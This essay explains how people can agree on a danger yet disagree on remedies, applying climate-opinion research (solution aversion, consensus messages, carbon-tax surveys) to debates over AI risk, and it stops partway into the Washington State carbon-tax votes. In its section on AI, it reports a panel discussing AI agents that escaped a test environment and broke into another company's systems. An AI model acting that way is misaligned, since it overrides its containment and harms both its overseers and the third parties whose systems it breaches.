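# Agreeing on AI risk and disagreeing about remedies

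## The difference between agreeing on a danger and agreeing on what to do

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can disagree about the diagnosis or the remedy. A diagnosis is a claim about what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be or how soon it might come. A remedy is a proposed response, such as a law, a standard, a pause or a treaty. These two disagreements are easy to confuse. For example, someone who opposes a pause in AI development may think the danger is small, or may think it is large but expect a pause to do nothing about it.

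Much of the argument is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of it is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The most serious fear is usually loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

### What people disagree about

Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, a September 2026 account of a panel, opens with questions that the public now faces. Can AI systems slip beyond human control? Should the industry slow down? Who decides how much risk is acceptable? Would a "kill switch" work? Someone who believes AI systems can slip beyond human control could still give almost any answer to the other questions.

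Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. They say the probability of loss of control depends on three conditions. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity. Two people may therefore agree that loss of control is unlikely for different reasons, one because they expect that AI will never be capable enough and the other because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

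Whether a remedy would work is a separate question from how large the danger is. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, collects executives' views on a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that market forces already push companies to release safe products and that no new laws are needed. If he is right about the market, a new law would remove little risk, however large the risk was to begin with.

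People also disagree about remedies because of the burdens they impose and who would bear them. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged that safety measures have "significant costs" but considered slower progress an acceptable tradeoff. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold would be exempt. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The revenue lost in a pause would fall mostly on AI companies, but the surveillance would affect everyone. People can share Hodak's objection whether they think the danger from AI is negligible or grave.

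People can also agree that AI development should slow down but disagree about who should have the authority to slow it. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, backed the idea of a slowdown but doubted that government officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model is fit for release. He preferred to give competitors a week or two to examine each other's models. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, also welcomed "deliberate pacing" but insisted that a handful of entities must not control it.

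### Doubting the science and doubting the response

Researchers who study public opinion on climate change have had to separate these questions for longer. In *Uncertain climate*, Poortinga, Spence and colleagues examined three kinds of doubt in Britain, all about the problem itself: whether the climate is warming, whether humans are the cause, and whether the effects will be harmful. Doubts about the effects were fairly common and the other two were much rarer, though all three were strongly related.

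For *What is climate change scepticism?*, Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) held discussions in spring 2010 with 47 members of the public in Bristol, in five groups that each met twice. Some participants questioned the ice-core records or the honesty of climate scientists. Others accepted that the climate was changing but saw little point in what people were doing about it. One could not believe that sorting glass from cardboard had much effect on the melting of the ice caps. Another observed that the world's governments had failed to put anything together at the Copenhagen climate conference a few months before, although they all said they needed to.

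Capstick and Pidgeon distinguished epistemic scepticism, which is doubt about the science, from response scepticism, which is doubt about the value of acting. A pure response sceptic accepts that a problem exists but doubts that the proposed responses will work or are worth their cost.

They then surveyed 500 British adults in February 2011, asking how far each agreed with 20 sceptical statements. They grouped the statements statistically by how similarly people answered them, and most fell into two clusters that roughly matched the two types of doubt. With the other clusters held constant, response scepticism was more strongly associated with low concern about climate change (a correlation of −0.40 with concern) than epistemic scepticism was (−0.25).

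That is a slightly odd result, since doubting a remedy is no reason to think the danger smaller. Capstick and Pidgeon suggest that fatalism may explain part of it, because people who think nothing can be done stop worrying. It could also be that people who are already unconcerned adopt the argument that action is pointless, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The cluster also included the statement that climate change is "a scam" and two statements about being tired of the subject, which probably account for some of the link with low concern. The survey does establish that asking people how worried they are is a poor way to measure how serious they think the danger is, because their answers also reflect what they think of the available responses.

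A communicator can answer doubts about the human cause of warming by pointing to the evidence and the level of agreement among scientists. But Capstick and Pidgeon consider doubts about whether a response is worthwhile more open to dispute, and say a person who holds them "cannot be said to be 'wrong'". They advise acknowledging these doubts as valid while making the case for collective action.

Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, take a less forgiving view of similar arguments. They use the phrase for arguments that accept climate change but justify doing nothing or too little about it. They drew up a first list from their own knowledge as social scientists, then refined it against written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries, ending with 12 arguments in four groups. Lamb (2020), in *How ‘discourses of delay’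 are used to slow climate action*, describes the groups as claims that the work is "not our job", that modest changes will be enough, that action costs too much, or that any effort is bound to fail.

The British politician Nigel Farage gave a "not our job" argument when he objected to closing smelters in a country that produces 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. A British minister who had heard that electric planes were on the horizon promised that technology would make harder choices unnecessary. The group about expense includes the claim that climate policy will hurt the poor and the advice to keep policy modest to avoid losing public support. The surrender group includes the beliefs that societies cannot change so much and that catastrophe is already certain.

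Some of these arguments are plainly reasonable when some people make them. Lamb and colleagues concede that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. They write that an argument becomes one of delay when it misrepresents the situation, stirs up conflict where consensus was possible, or makes action look hopeless. An outsider would find that test hard to apply. When a German minister defended a low carbon price for the sake of "social peace", Lamb and colleagues allowed that this might be sensible, and counted it as delay only if its advocate made no effort to win support for something stronger. They did not measure how often people use the 12 arguments or how persuasive the arguments are.

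Stern (2020) argues in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that supporters of action can also cause delay, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting anything incremental.

### A rule for backing a remedy

A small calculation shows how these judgements combine. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the size of the loss if it happens, e the share of the risk that a remedy would remove, and c the remedy's cost. A person backs the remedy when

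p × L × e > c.

Here p × L is the expected loss without the remedy. Multiplying it by e gives the gain, which is the part of that loss the remedy would avoid. The example below compares a costly remedy, with c = 2, to a mild one that removes half as much risk, with c = 0.3. L is 100 in arbitrary units, and costs are in the same units.

Ann thinks the harm has a 10% chance of happening and that the costly remedy would remove half the risk. Ben agrees with Ann about the 10% but expects the remedy to remove only a tenth of the risk. Cat expects the remedy to work as well as Ann does, but puts the chance of harm at 2%.

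| | Chance of harm (p) | Share of risk the costly remedy removes (e) | Costly remedy: gain, and net of its cost of 2 | Mild remedy: gain, and net of its cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 50% | 5, net 3 | 2.5, net 2.2 |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 1, net −1 | 0.5, net 0.2 |
| Cat | 2% | 50% | 1, net −1 | 0.5, net 0.2 |

Ann and Ben have the same diagnosis, but Ann backs the costly remedy and Ben opposes it. Cat opposes it by exactly the same margin as Ben, even though their estimates of the probability of harm differ fivefold.

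Ann would need different arguments to persuade Ben and Cat. More evidence of danger is a poor way to persuade Ben, who would have to put the chance of harm above 20%, twice Ann's estimate, before the costly remedy looked worthwhile. Convincing Ben that the remedy removes more than a fifth of the risk would be enough. Showing that the remedy works better would not persuade Cat, whose expected loss is 2% of 100, or 2. The costly remedy also costs 2, so even a perfect version would only break even. Cat would change sides if the chance of harm seemed higher than 4%, or if the remedy cost less.

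All three back the mild remedy. Ann still prefers the costly one, with a net gain of 3 against 2.2, and has reason to hold out for it because, by Ann's estimate, the mild remedy leaves three quarters of the risk in place. But if Ann holds out and the result is no remedy, Ann forgoes the 2.2, which is the sort of delay Stern describes. The agreement is also fragile, since Ben and Cat would both stop backing the mild remedy if it cost 0.6 instead of 0.3.

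The rule is a simplification. It gives everyone the same c, though a pause may burden a company and a member of the public very differently. It leaves out who has the authority to decide, so it cannot represent the difference between Musk and Nadella. It also treats the four quantities as independent, but people may show solution aversion, doubting that a problem is real or serious because they dislike the solution attached to it. A high c would then lower a person's p.

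### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

Climate scientists have already measured a warming trend, whereas the risk of losing control of AI is largely a forecast. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence for some AI harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but the evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible so far, and advised policymakers to treat the finding as a baseline for monitoring and not as an upper limit on the risk.

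The Stanford panel discussed an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, worked together, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident is a good reason to revise p, but it doesn't establish a value for p, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate one. The lack of such a record weakens Capstick and Pidgeon's contrast. Someone who denies that the planet has warmed is mistaken about a measurement. Cat may also be mistaken in putting p at 2%, but Ann has no comparable measurement to support her 10%.

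The other difficulty is that choosing a remedy involves values as well as facts. People have to decide how much surveillance to tolerate for a lower chance of disaster, and how much medical progress it would be right to postpone. Two people with the same estimates of p and e could decide differently without either having made an error. Climate policy raises such questions too, but there governments have at least agreed on a target in the Paris Agreement, and Lamb and colleagues can judge new fossil-fuel projects against its limit of 1.5°C of warming. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI risk. Anyone who calls an opponent of an AI pause a delayer is therefore assuming that a pause is due, which is the point in dispute.

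Anyone who wants agreement in a dispute over AI therefore has to establish whether the parties disagree about the danger, the remedy, or the motives of the people proposing it. They then have to decide whether to start by trying to bring Cat's estimate of the danger closer to Ann's or by looking for a remedy that Ann, Ben and Cat can all accept without changing their views.

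## Experiments on whether disliking a solution makes people doubt the problem

If Cat put the chance of harm at only 2% because the evidence looked thin, better evidence might raise that estimate. But if the low estimate came from solution aversion, proposing a different remedy might raise it more than any amount of evidence would.

Campbell and Kay (2014) coined the term "solution aversion" in *Solution Aversion* and tested the idea in four studies. They wanted to explain the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the United States over climate science. Earlier researchers had also suspected that Republicans had a motive for doubt, but Campbell and Kay thought the motive was aversion to the usual solutions rather than to the problem itself. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*,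 a press release from their university.

### The four studies

One of the four studies was correlational and dealt with the environment. The other three were experiments, with 120 to 188 participants each, on climate change, air pollution that harms the lungs, and violent break-ins.

In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some participants then evaluated a proposal for government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a free-market approach, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement had predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The choice of policy made no difference among Democrats.

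The experimenters decided which policy each person read about, so the policy must have affected the belief, unless the two groups of Republicans happened to differ from the start. A single survey, like Capstick and Pidgeon's, could not have established whether the doubt or the dislike of the remedy came first. The two percentages do not show whether regulation made Republicans more doubtful than they would have been without reading about any policy, or whether the market solution made them less so.

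The crime experiment reversed the political sides. Participants considered violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun-control laws as the proposed solution. When the solution was looser laws, people with liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. This matters because the climate result alone would also fit the idea that conservatives are simply more hostile to science. Kay argued against labelling any group "anti-science", and said that particular problems have solutions that threaten some people more than others. The climate experiment found no effect among Democrats, which fits this explanation because few Democrats are likely to find green technology threatening.

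*Why free marketeers don't accept climate science*, a 2014 column in the Bangor Daily News, compares solution aversion to a visit to the doctor. If the doctor prescribed a year of gruelling treatment, you might question the diagnosis and insist on a second opinion, whereas you might just take a pill.

The comparison is helpful, but the patient in it is behaving sensibly. Suppose someone expects remedies to work as well as Cat does, but is unsure whether the chance of harm is 2% or 10%. By the rule in the previous section, the mild remedy is worth having if the chance is above 1.2%, so this person can back it without finding out more. The costly remedy is worth having only if the chance is above 4%, so the decision depends on which figure is right, and a second opinion is worth getting. A costly remedy is therefore a good reason to check the diagnosis more carefully, but not a reason to believe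 it is wrong. Campbell and Kay, however, found a change in what people believed.

### Geoengineering instead of emission limits

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a similar question and published the final version in 2015 as *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. They recruited about 3,000 people, half from a nationally representative panel in the United States and half from one in England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or whitening clouds to reflect sunlight.

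Participants first read one of three news stories. In one, a body of scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide than the United Nations target. In another, the same body called for more investment in geoengineering as a necessary and more effective alternative to stricter limits. A control group read about a local rule on who pays for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, a composite of real research papers, which reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought and that planned emission limits would not prevent a string of disasters. Participants rated how convincing the research was, whether its authors were biased and whether its computer models were reliable. They also answered general questions about climate change, such as whether temperatures are rising and how much risk this poses.

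Kahan and colleagues divided people by their values instead of by party. Hierarchical individualists prize commerce and industry and are comfortable with social rank. Egalitarian communitarians are wary of commerce because they see it as a source of injustice. The study tested a theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people credit or dismiss evidence in ways that fit the values of their group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can do that person a lot of harm.

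The two groups disagreed less about the article after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the one about emission limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 of a standard deviation higher, enough to move someone from the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about seven places. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. These shifts largely offset each other, so the average rating hardly changed.

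Compared with the control group, however, the geoengineering story did not reduce disagreement. The difference between the two stories came from the emission story, which in the American sample pushed the two sides further apart than they were after reading about traffic lights. This suggests an answer to the question that Campbell and Kay's percentages left open. Proposing a remedy that one side dislikes may increase disagreement more than proposing one it likes reduces it.

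The stories had an even weaker effect on people's general view of the danger. The emission story somewhat strengthened the link between hierarchical values and dismissing climate risk, but the overall gap between the two groups on that question did not differ significantly between stories. Kahan and colleagues changed how people judged a piece of evidence they had just read, but could not show that they had narrowed the disagreement about climate change itself. Readers of the geoengineering story were slightly more worried about the climate than the control group, although some commentators had feared that talk of a technical fix would make people complacent.

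The news stories differed in their pictures as well as their remedies. The one about emission limits showed billowing smokestacks and women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, whereas the other showed artists' impressions of new machines. Kahan and colleagues chose the pictures to vary the whole cultural meaning of the issue, but this choice makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from the policy.

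### Three explanations for the same result

When people doubt a problem more after hearing of a solution they dislike, at least three processes could be responsible.

Campbell and Kay attribute their results to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants. If the remedy for warming is a carbon tax, an opponent of taxes has a reason to hope that warming is not real, and may examine the evidence less fairly. Kahan and colleagues also propose motivated reasoning, but in their account the motive is to stay in good standing with one's group.

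People may also follow their party. Many voters have little time to study climate science and reasonably rely on politicians they trust. A Republican can infer from the words "carbon tax" that a statement comes from the other side's campaign, and from "free market" that it comes from the Republican side. This voter could doubt the first statement without disliking the tax or weighing any evidence. Campbell rejected this explanation in an interview with VICE News, saying, "It's about ideology not about party membership." The crime experiment supports Campbell a little because it sorted people by their views on guns, but those views follow party lines too closely for the experiment to rule out party loyalty. The English half of Kahan and colleagues' sample is perhaps better evidence, because it showed a smaller version of the same pattern, which American party loyalties could hardly have produced.

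The remaining possibility is that the doubters are reasoning well. A source who favours a policy may exaggerate the problem to win support for it, and a careful reader should allow for that. Suppose a reader thinks at first that a danger is equally likely to be serious or minor. An impartial scientist would call it serious 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were minor, so a reader who hears "serious" from this scientist should be 90% sure that it is. Now suppose the scientist is also campaigning for a carbon tax, and the reader thinks there is an even chance that such a campaigner would say "serious" whatever the truth. The reader would then expect to hear "serious" 95% of the time if the danger were serious and 55% of the time if it were minor, and on hearing it should be only 95/(95 + 55), or about 63%, sure.

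The reader's confidence has fallen from 90% to 63% without any bias. A reader who favours free markets may well suspect that advocates of regulation want it for its own sake, but not suspect the same of someone who recommends new technology. This difference in suspicion would produce the pattern Campbell and Kay found among Republicans.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the experiment at a time.

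| Change to the experiment | Motivated reasoning | Following one's party | Suspicion of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the remedy cost the participant more | Doubt grows | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the participant's own party backs the remedy | Little change | Doubt mostly disappears | Little change |
| Have someone unconnected with the evidence propose the remedy | Little change | Little change | Doubt mostly disappears |

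Paying people for accurate answers would also help. It gives them a reason to resist wishful thinking and to stop repeating a party line they do not believe, but no reason to trust a source they sincerely doubt.

Kahan and colleagues nearly made the change in the table's last row. The news stories described the scientists who called for emission limits or geoengineering as unaffiliated with the researchers whose article participants judged. The remedy still affected how people rated the article. Suspicion of an author with a stake in the remedy cannot easily explain that, although a reader who distrusts climate scientists in general might not care which of them proposed the remedy.

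In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested directly whether a disliked policy damages the credibility of its advocate. They showed 2,453 American adults an opinion article by a fictional scientist, Dr Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Dr Wilson either only described the danger, also recommended a mild law that would warn the public, or also recommended a controversial law that would mandate a solution. For flu, the mild law required signs about hand-washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one required every American to get a flu shot each year.

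Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Dr Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone. On climate change, calling for the controversial law made practically no difference (0.01 points), and calling for the mild law raised credibility by 0.29. On severe weather, calling for either law raised it. So readers sometimes trust a scientist less because of the policy the scientist favours, but there was no sign of this on climate change, the subject for which solution aversion is best known. These are averages over all readers, though, so a loss of trust among conservatives could have cancelled a gain among liberals. Beall and colleagues measured trust in the scientist, not belief in the danger, so their results apply to only one step of the explanation.

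### An experiment on excuses

Motivated reasoning is difficult to test because researchers cannot randomly assign motives as easily as reading material, and they cannot assign party affiliation at all. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) used money to create a motive. Their paper is a registered report, which means a journal accepted the research plan before the data existed, so they could not have changed their hypotheses to suit the results or left the study unpublished because it failed. They surveyed 4,000 American adults, broadly representative of the population.

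In the main comparison, about 800 people learned of a $20 donation to an organisation that fights climate change, and could either let the donation stand or keep the money. A control group of about 800 others could only decide how to divide $20 between two climate charities. All participants were then asked, without warning, how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. One participant in ten had a chance of receiving the money at stake, which included up to $4 for an accurate guess.

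Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected people who could take the $20 to report more doubt among scientists than the control group did. They reasoned that people who take money at the climate's expense will want an excuse, and could tell themselves that scientists are divided, so taking the money does little harm.

They found no evidence of this. Some 41% of those who could take the $20 took it, so many people had something to excuse. But those who could take the money guessed, on average, that 33.3 scientists in a hundred were doubters, compared with 35.6 in the control group. This small difference was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted and could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 fewer doubters to 0.8 more, so any effect in the predicted direction was probably small. Even if the effect were 0.8 and came entirely from the 41% who took the money, they would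 have inflated their guesses by only about two scientists in a hundred.

This last calculation assumes that people who left the donation alone did not change their beliefs, but they may have. In an unplanned analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found that the lower guesses were even lower among people who had faced the temptation, possibly because giving up $20 made some of them take climate change more seriously. That could have hidden an opposite shift among those who took the money.

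Two other comparisons also failed to support the hypotheses. About half of participants chose a slanted video that played down the science over one that followed it, whether or not they had been able to take the donation (49.7% and 51.5%). People were also not significantly more likely to take the money when they knew in advance that they could watch the slanted video afterwards.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann did not test solution aversion, since they mentioned no tax, regulation or other policy. They gave people a reason to excuse something they had just done, whereas an opponent of carbon taxes has a reason to resist something the government might do. They suggested that their motive may have been too weak compared with others, especially the wish to hold beliefs that fit one's political identity. In their control group, Republicans guessed 13 more doubters than Democrats did, a far larger gap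 than any the $20 produced. They also considered a simpler explanation, that motivated reasoning matters very little in this area. Perhaps most people see nothing wrong with harming the climate a little, and so need no excuse.

The study should still lower confidence in the motivated explanation somewhat. Psychologists have often explained climate denial as a belief people hold because it is convenient. Participants in this study had a financial reason to adopt a convenient belief but did not adopt it, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small shift.

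### Tests on other messages and other problems

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies, with 3,216 participants in all, of three highly cited ways of presenting climate change. They found only limited evidence that these persuaded anyone. They then ran the megastudy, testing the ten most-cited strategies on one sample of 13,544 Americans and measuring the same outcomes for each, so that the strategies could be compared directly.

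Six of the ten messages changed more than one of the preregistered attitudes. The effects ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes. The most effective messages shifted several possible causes of persuasion at once, so the researchers could say little about why those messages worked.

The most important finding for solution aversion is that the messages persuaded Republicans about as much as Democrats. Campbell and Kay's theory predicts a difference. If many Republicans doubt climate change because they fear regulation, a message that removes the fear should move Republicans a good deal and Democrats hardly at all, as it did in 2014. Voelkel and colleagues, who include Campbell, conclude that their results are inconsistent with theories that predict a targeted message will work much better on its target audience. The results count against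 large effects from tailoring messages in general, but the study did not measure what happens when one solution replaces another.

The idea has found more support in research on COVID-19. *Not my pandemic* (2021) reports an experiment in which 438 Americans considered the disease with the emphasis on either government regulations or market-oriented solutions. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the emphasis was on regulation. The climate experiment found the same pattern, but COVID-19 was only about a year old, so people had had less time to form fixed opinions about it. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of the vaccines when the emphasis was on market-oriented solutions. Because that is a change of mind about a remedy and doesn't show that they doubted the risks of the disease, only the result for conservatives is solution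 aversion in the strict sense.

### How large the effect is

The gap between 22% and 55% is the most striking result in this research and probably the least reliable. Even if Campbell and Kay used their largest sample, 188 people, for the climate experiment, and half were Republicans, there would have been only 47 Republicans for each policy. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the 33-point gap is about 19 points either way. A gap of less than about 20 points would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect is smaller than that, any study of this size that finds a significant effect will overstate it.

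Kahan and colleagues provide a useful check on Campbell and Kay's result, because they compared similar remedies, regulation and technology, with many more people. If people's underlying opinions follow a bell curve, moving the share of believers from 22% to 55% takes a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. Hierarchical individualists in Kahan and colleagues' study moved by 0.17, which would have raised Campbell and Kay's 22% to about 27%. Campbell and Kay measured a belief about future temperatures, while Kahan and colleagues measured a judgement of a particular article, but there is no obvious reason why the belief should be so much easier to change. Kahan and colleagues' own results suggest it is harder, since they could not narrow the gap on climate risk in general.

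A gain of five points would be similar to the gains from the best messages in the megastudy. Campbell and Kay acknowledged that larger samples would give a clearer picture. If about 40% of people agree to begin with, reliably detecting a difference of 4 points takes roughly 2,400 people for each policy.

Solution aversion is probably real but small. Experiments on climate change, crime and COVID-19 found effects in the same direction, and both liberals and conservatives showed it when they disliked the remedy. None of this evidence comes from AI. It also does not support the claim that most people who doubt a problem do so because they dislike the proposed remedy, or establish that those who do are reasoning badly.

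An effect of a few points can still matter in a close vote, and there is no harm in describing a danger without a divisive remedy. Switching to a remedy that doubters prefer is less clearly helpful. When Kahan and colleagues replaced emission limits with geoengineering, credence fell among egalitarian communitarians about as much as it rose among hierarchical individualists.

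## Climate change: explaining the problem compared with explaining the policy

Campaigners can try to build support for a climate policy by convincing people that the danger is real, or by assuming people already believe this and explaining what the policy would do. Neither approach requires changing the policy, and researchers have tested both on large samples.

### Telling people that scientists agree

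The best-studied way to persuade people that a problem exists is the consensus message, a statement of what share of experts agree on a fact. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but in 2014 only 12% of Americans estimated that share at 90% or higher.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed that correcting this mistake leads to other changes, making perceived agreement a "gateway" belief. In this model, people who learn that scientists agree become more certain that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause. These beliefs make them worry more, and the beliefs and the worry together make them want more action.

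The researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the beginning and end of a survey. In between, most saw a message about the scientific consensus in one of several forms, such as a sentence or a pie chart, while a control group saw none. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points relative to the control group. For each point their estimate rose, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, belief that humans cause it by 0.15, and worry by 0.07. Worry also rose slightly as either belief rose. Support for action rose by 0.08 points for each extra point of either belief, and by 0.19 for each extra point of worry.

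Multiplied along the chain, these figures imply that a message that raises the estimate by 12.8 points should raise belief in climate change by 1.5 points, belief in the human cause by 1.9 and worry by 1.3. Together, these changes should raise support for action by only about half a point out of 100. Support across the whole sample rose by more than that, from 75.2 to 76.9, but the sample includes the control group, so this rise does not show how much the message contributed.

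The evidence for the later steps is also weaker than for the first. Van der Linden and colleagues assigned the messages at random, so they can be confident that the messages caused the higher estimates. But they could not randomly assign people to become more worried. People whose worry rose during the survey tended to want more action by the end, but something else may have raised both, such as a wish to give consistent answers. Solution aversion would reverse the influence, with people's views on action affecting how much they worry.

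Participants said only whether people should be doing more or less about climate change, and "more" is an easy answer to give when nobody has mentioned a tax.

Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats to consensus messages, perhaps partly because Democrats' views were already closer to the consensus. This result counts in the model's favour, because some researchers, including Kahan, had argued that such messages would fail with people whose politics inclined them to doubt climate change, or might even backfire.

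*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested consensus messages on a much larger scale, randomly assigning 10,527 people to read one of three statements. One was the standard message about the 97%, and another added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

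| Outcome | Effect of the standard message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people by about 18 places, and an effect of 0.02 would move them by less than one. The data slightly favoured the conclusion that the message had no effect at all on support for action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis did not change this result.

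Even the large effect at the top of the table is easy to overrate, because some participants were probably just remembering the number they had been shown. They read the figure of 97%, answered a question about the film *Dune 2*, and then estimated how many climate scientists agree.

The researchers could not test the gateway chain because they had not measured all the beliefs beforehand. But the effect they found on support for action is about what the chain predicts. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of around 25 points, a gain of half a point is 0.02 standard deviations. So the gateway model may be right about how a consensus message works, even though a campaigner who uses one could expect hardly any extra support for action.

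The participants were not typical of their countries. Most came from social media and mailing lists, 68% had a university degree, and on average they already put scientific agreement at 85%. People who started with lower estimates changed them more, so a less informed audience might respond more strongly. However, the effects on belief were close to those in two earlier meta-analyses, which drew mostly on American studies. One of these meta-analyses also found that such messages had no effect on support for public action.

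### Telling people how a policy works

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries that produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide. In every country, about three-quarters or more agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their country should fight it, but people disagreed much more about how to fight it.

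The survey covered three remedies in detail: a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a public programme of green infrastructure, and a carbon tax with the revenue returned to everyone in equal cash payments by the government. Among respondents in rich countries, 58% supported the infrastructure programme, 43% the ban and 37% the tax.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that support for climate policies depended mainly on what people expected the policies to do. Beliefs about whether a policy would work accounted for 24% of the variation in support, expected losses to one's own household for 15%, and expected losses to poor households for 8%. Worry about the consequences of climate change accounted for only 4%, and knowing that it is real and caused by humans for 2%.

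In the rule from the first section, effectiveness is e and the loss to one's own household is part of c. The rule has no term for fairness to the poor, which evidently also matters to people. Most respondents in rich countries expected the policies to reduce emissions, but fewer than a fifth expected their own household to gain financially. They were therefore more like someone who agrees with Ann about everything except the cost than like Ben, who doubts that the remedy works.

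Some of these beliefs were wrong. Poor households tend to spend less on fuel than rich ones, so a carbon tax that returns its revenue in equal payments gives them more, on average, than it takes. Yet at most a quarter of respondents in rich countries thought low-income earners would gain from it.

People who dislike a tax might call it unfair or useless just to justify their dislike. To check for motivated reasoning, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ran an extra survey of 1,000 Americans in which they rewarded accurate answers. The rewards barely changed what people said about the policies or how closely these beliefs were linked to support. This makes it more likely that people who called the tax unfair really believed it was.

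The researchers then used videos to find out which information changes people's minds. Some participants watched a two-to-three-minute video about the effects of climate change in their own country, such as heatwaves, forest fires and flooding. Others watched a five-minute video about how the three policies work. It covered their benefits and their drawbacks, such as the higher price of electric cars and, for Americans, a rise of about 40 cents a gallon in the price of petrol. A third group watched both videos, and a control group watched neither.

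The policies video raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. The average gain was 27% of the support in the control group. Support rose by about 15 percentage points in Germany, from 27%, and by about 9 points in China, from 79%. The video had a smaller effect on support for the car ban and the smallest effect on support for the infrastructure programme, which was already the most popular of the three policies. Across all countries, the share of people who believed that low-income earners would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%.

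The video about the effects of climate change made people more concerned and more willing to sign a petition and to promise part of a possible lottery prize to a reforestation charity. But it had little effect on support for the policies, and that effect was statistically significant in very few countries. Charities therefore have good reason to describe the danger when looking for donors, but a government that wants support for a tax would do better to explain the tax. Describing the effects and explaining the policies together worked best, with a gain about equal to the sum of the separate gains.

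The comparison slightly disadvantages the video about the danger, which was only about half as long. It also had little room to change minds, because few respondents doubted the danger to begin with. Outright denial was below 10% in most countries and around 12% in the United States. The result may not apply to a danger that many people, like Cat, still doubt.

Explaining a remedy also helps only if the facts are better than people suppose. The carbon tax gained the most support, probably because so many people wrongly thought it would hurt the poor. Someone who drives a long way to work and has no bus may be right to expect a loss, and a video will not change that. Even good news can fail to persuade. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research by Mildenberger and others on countries that already return carbon-tax revenue to residents. Telling people the size of their rebate had very little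 effect in Switzerland and a negative effect in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

### Washington State votes on a carbon tax

Nobody argued against the policies in the video experiment, but voters in Washington State heard from both sides before they rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. These were the first such votes in the United States.

The 2016 carbon tax proposal, Initiative 732, came from Carbon Washington, a small group led by the economist Yoram Bauman. The state would have returned the revenue by cutting its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, giving rebates to low-income working families and lowering taxes on manufacturers. Bauman hoped that a tax that did not enlarge the state budget would appeal to moderates and conservatives as well as liberals.

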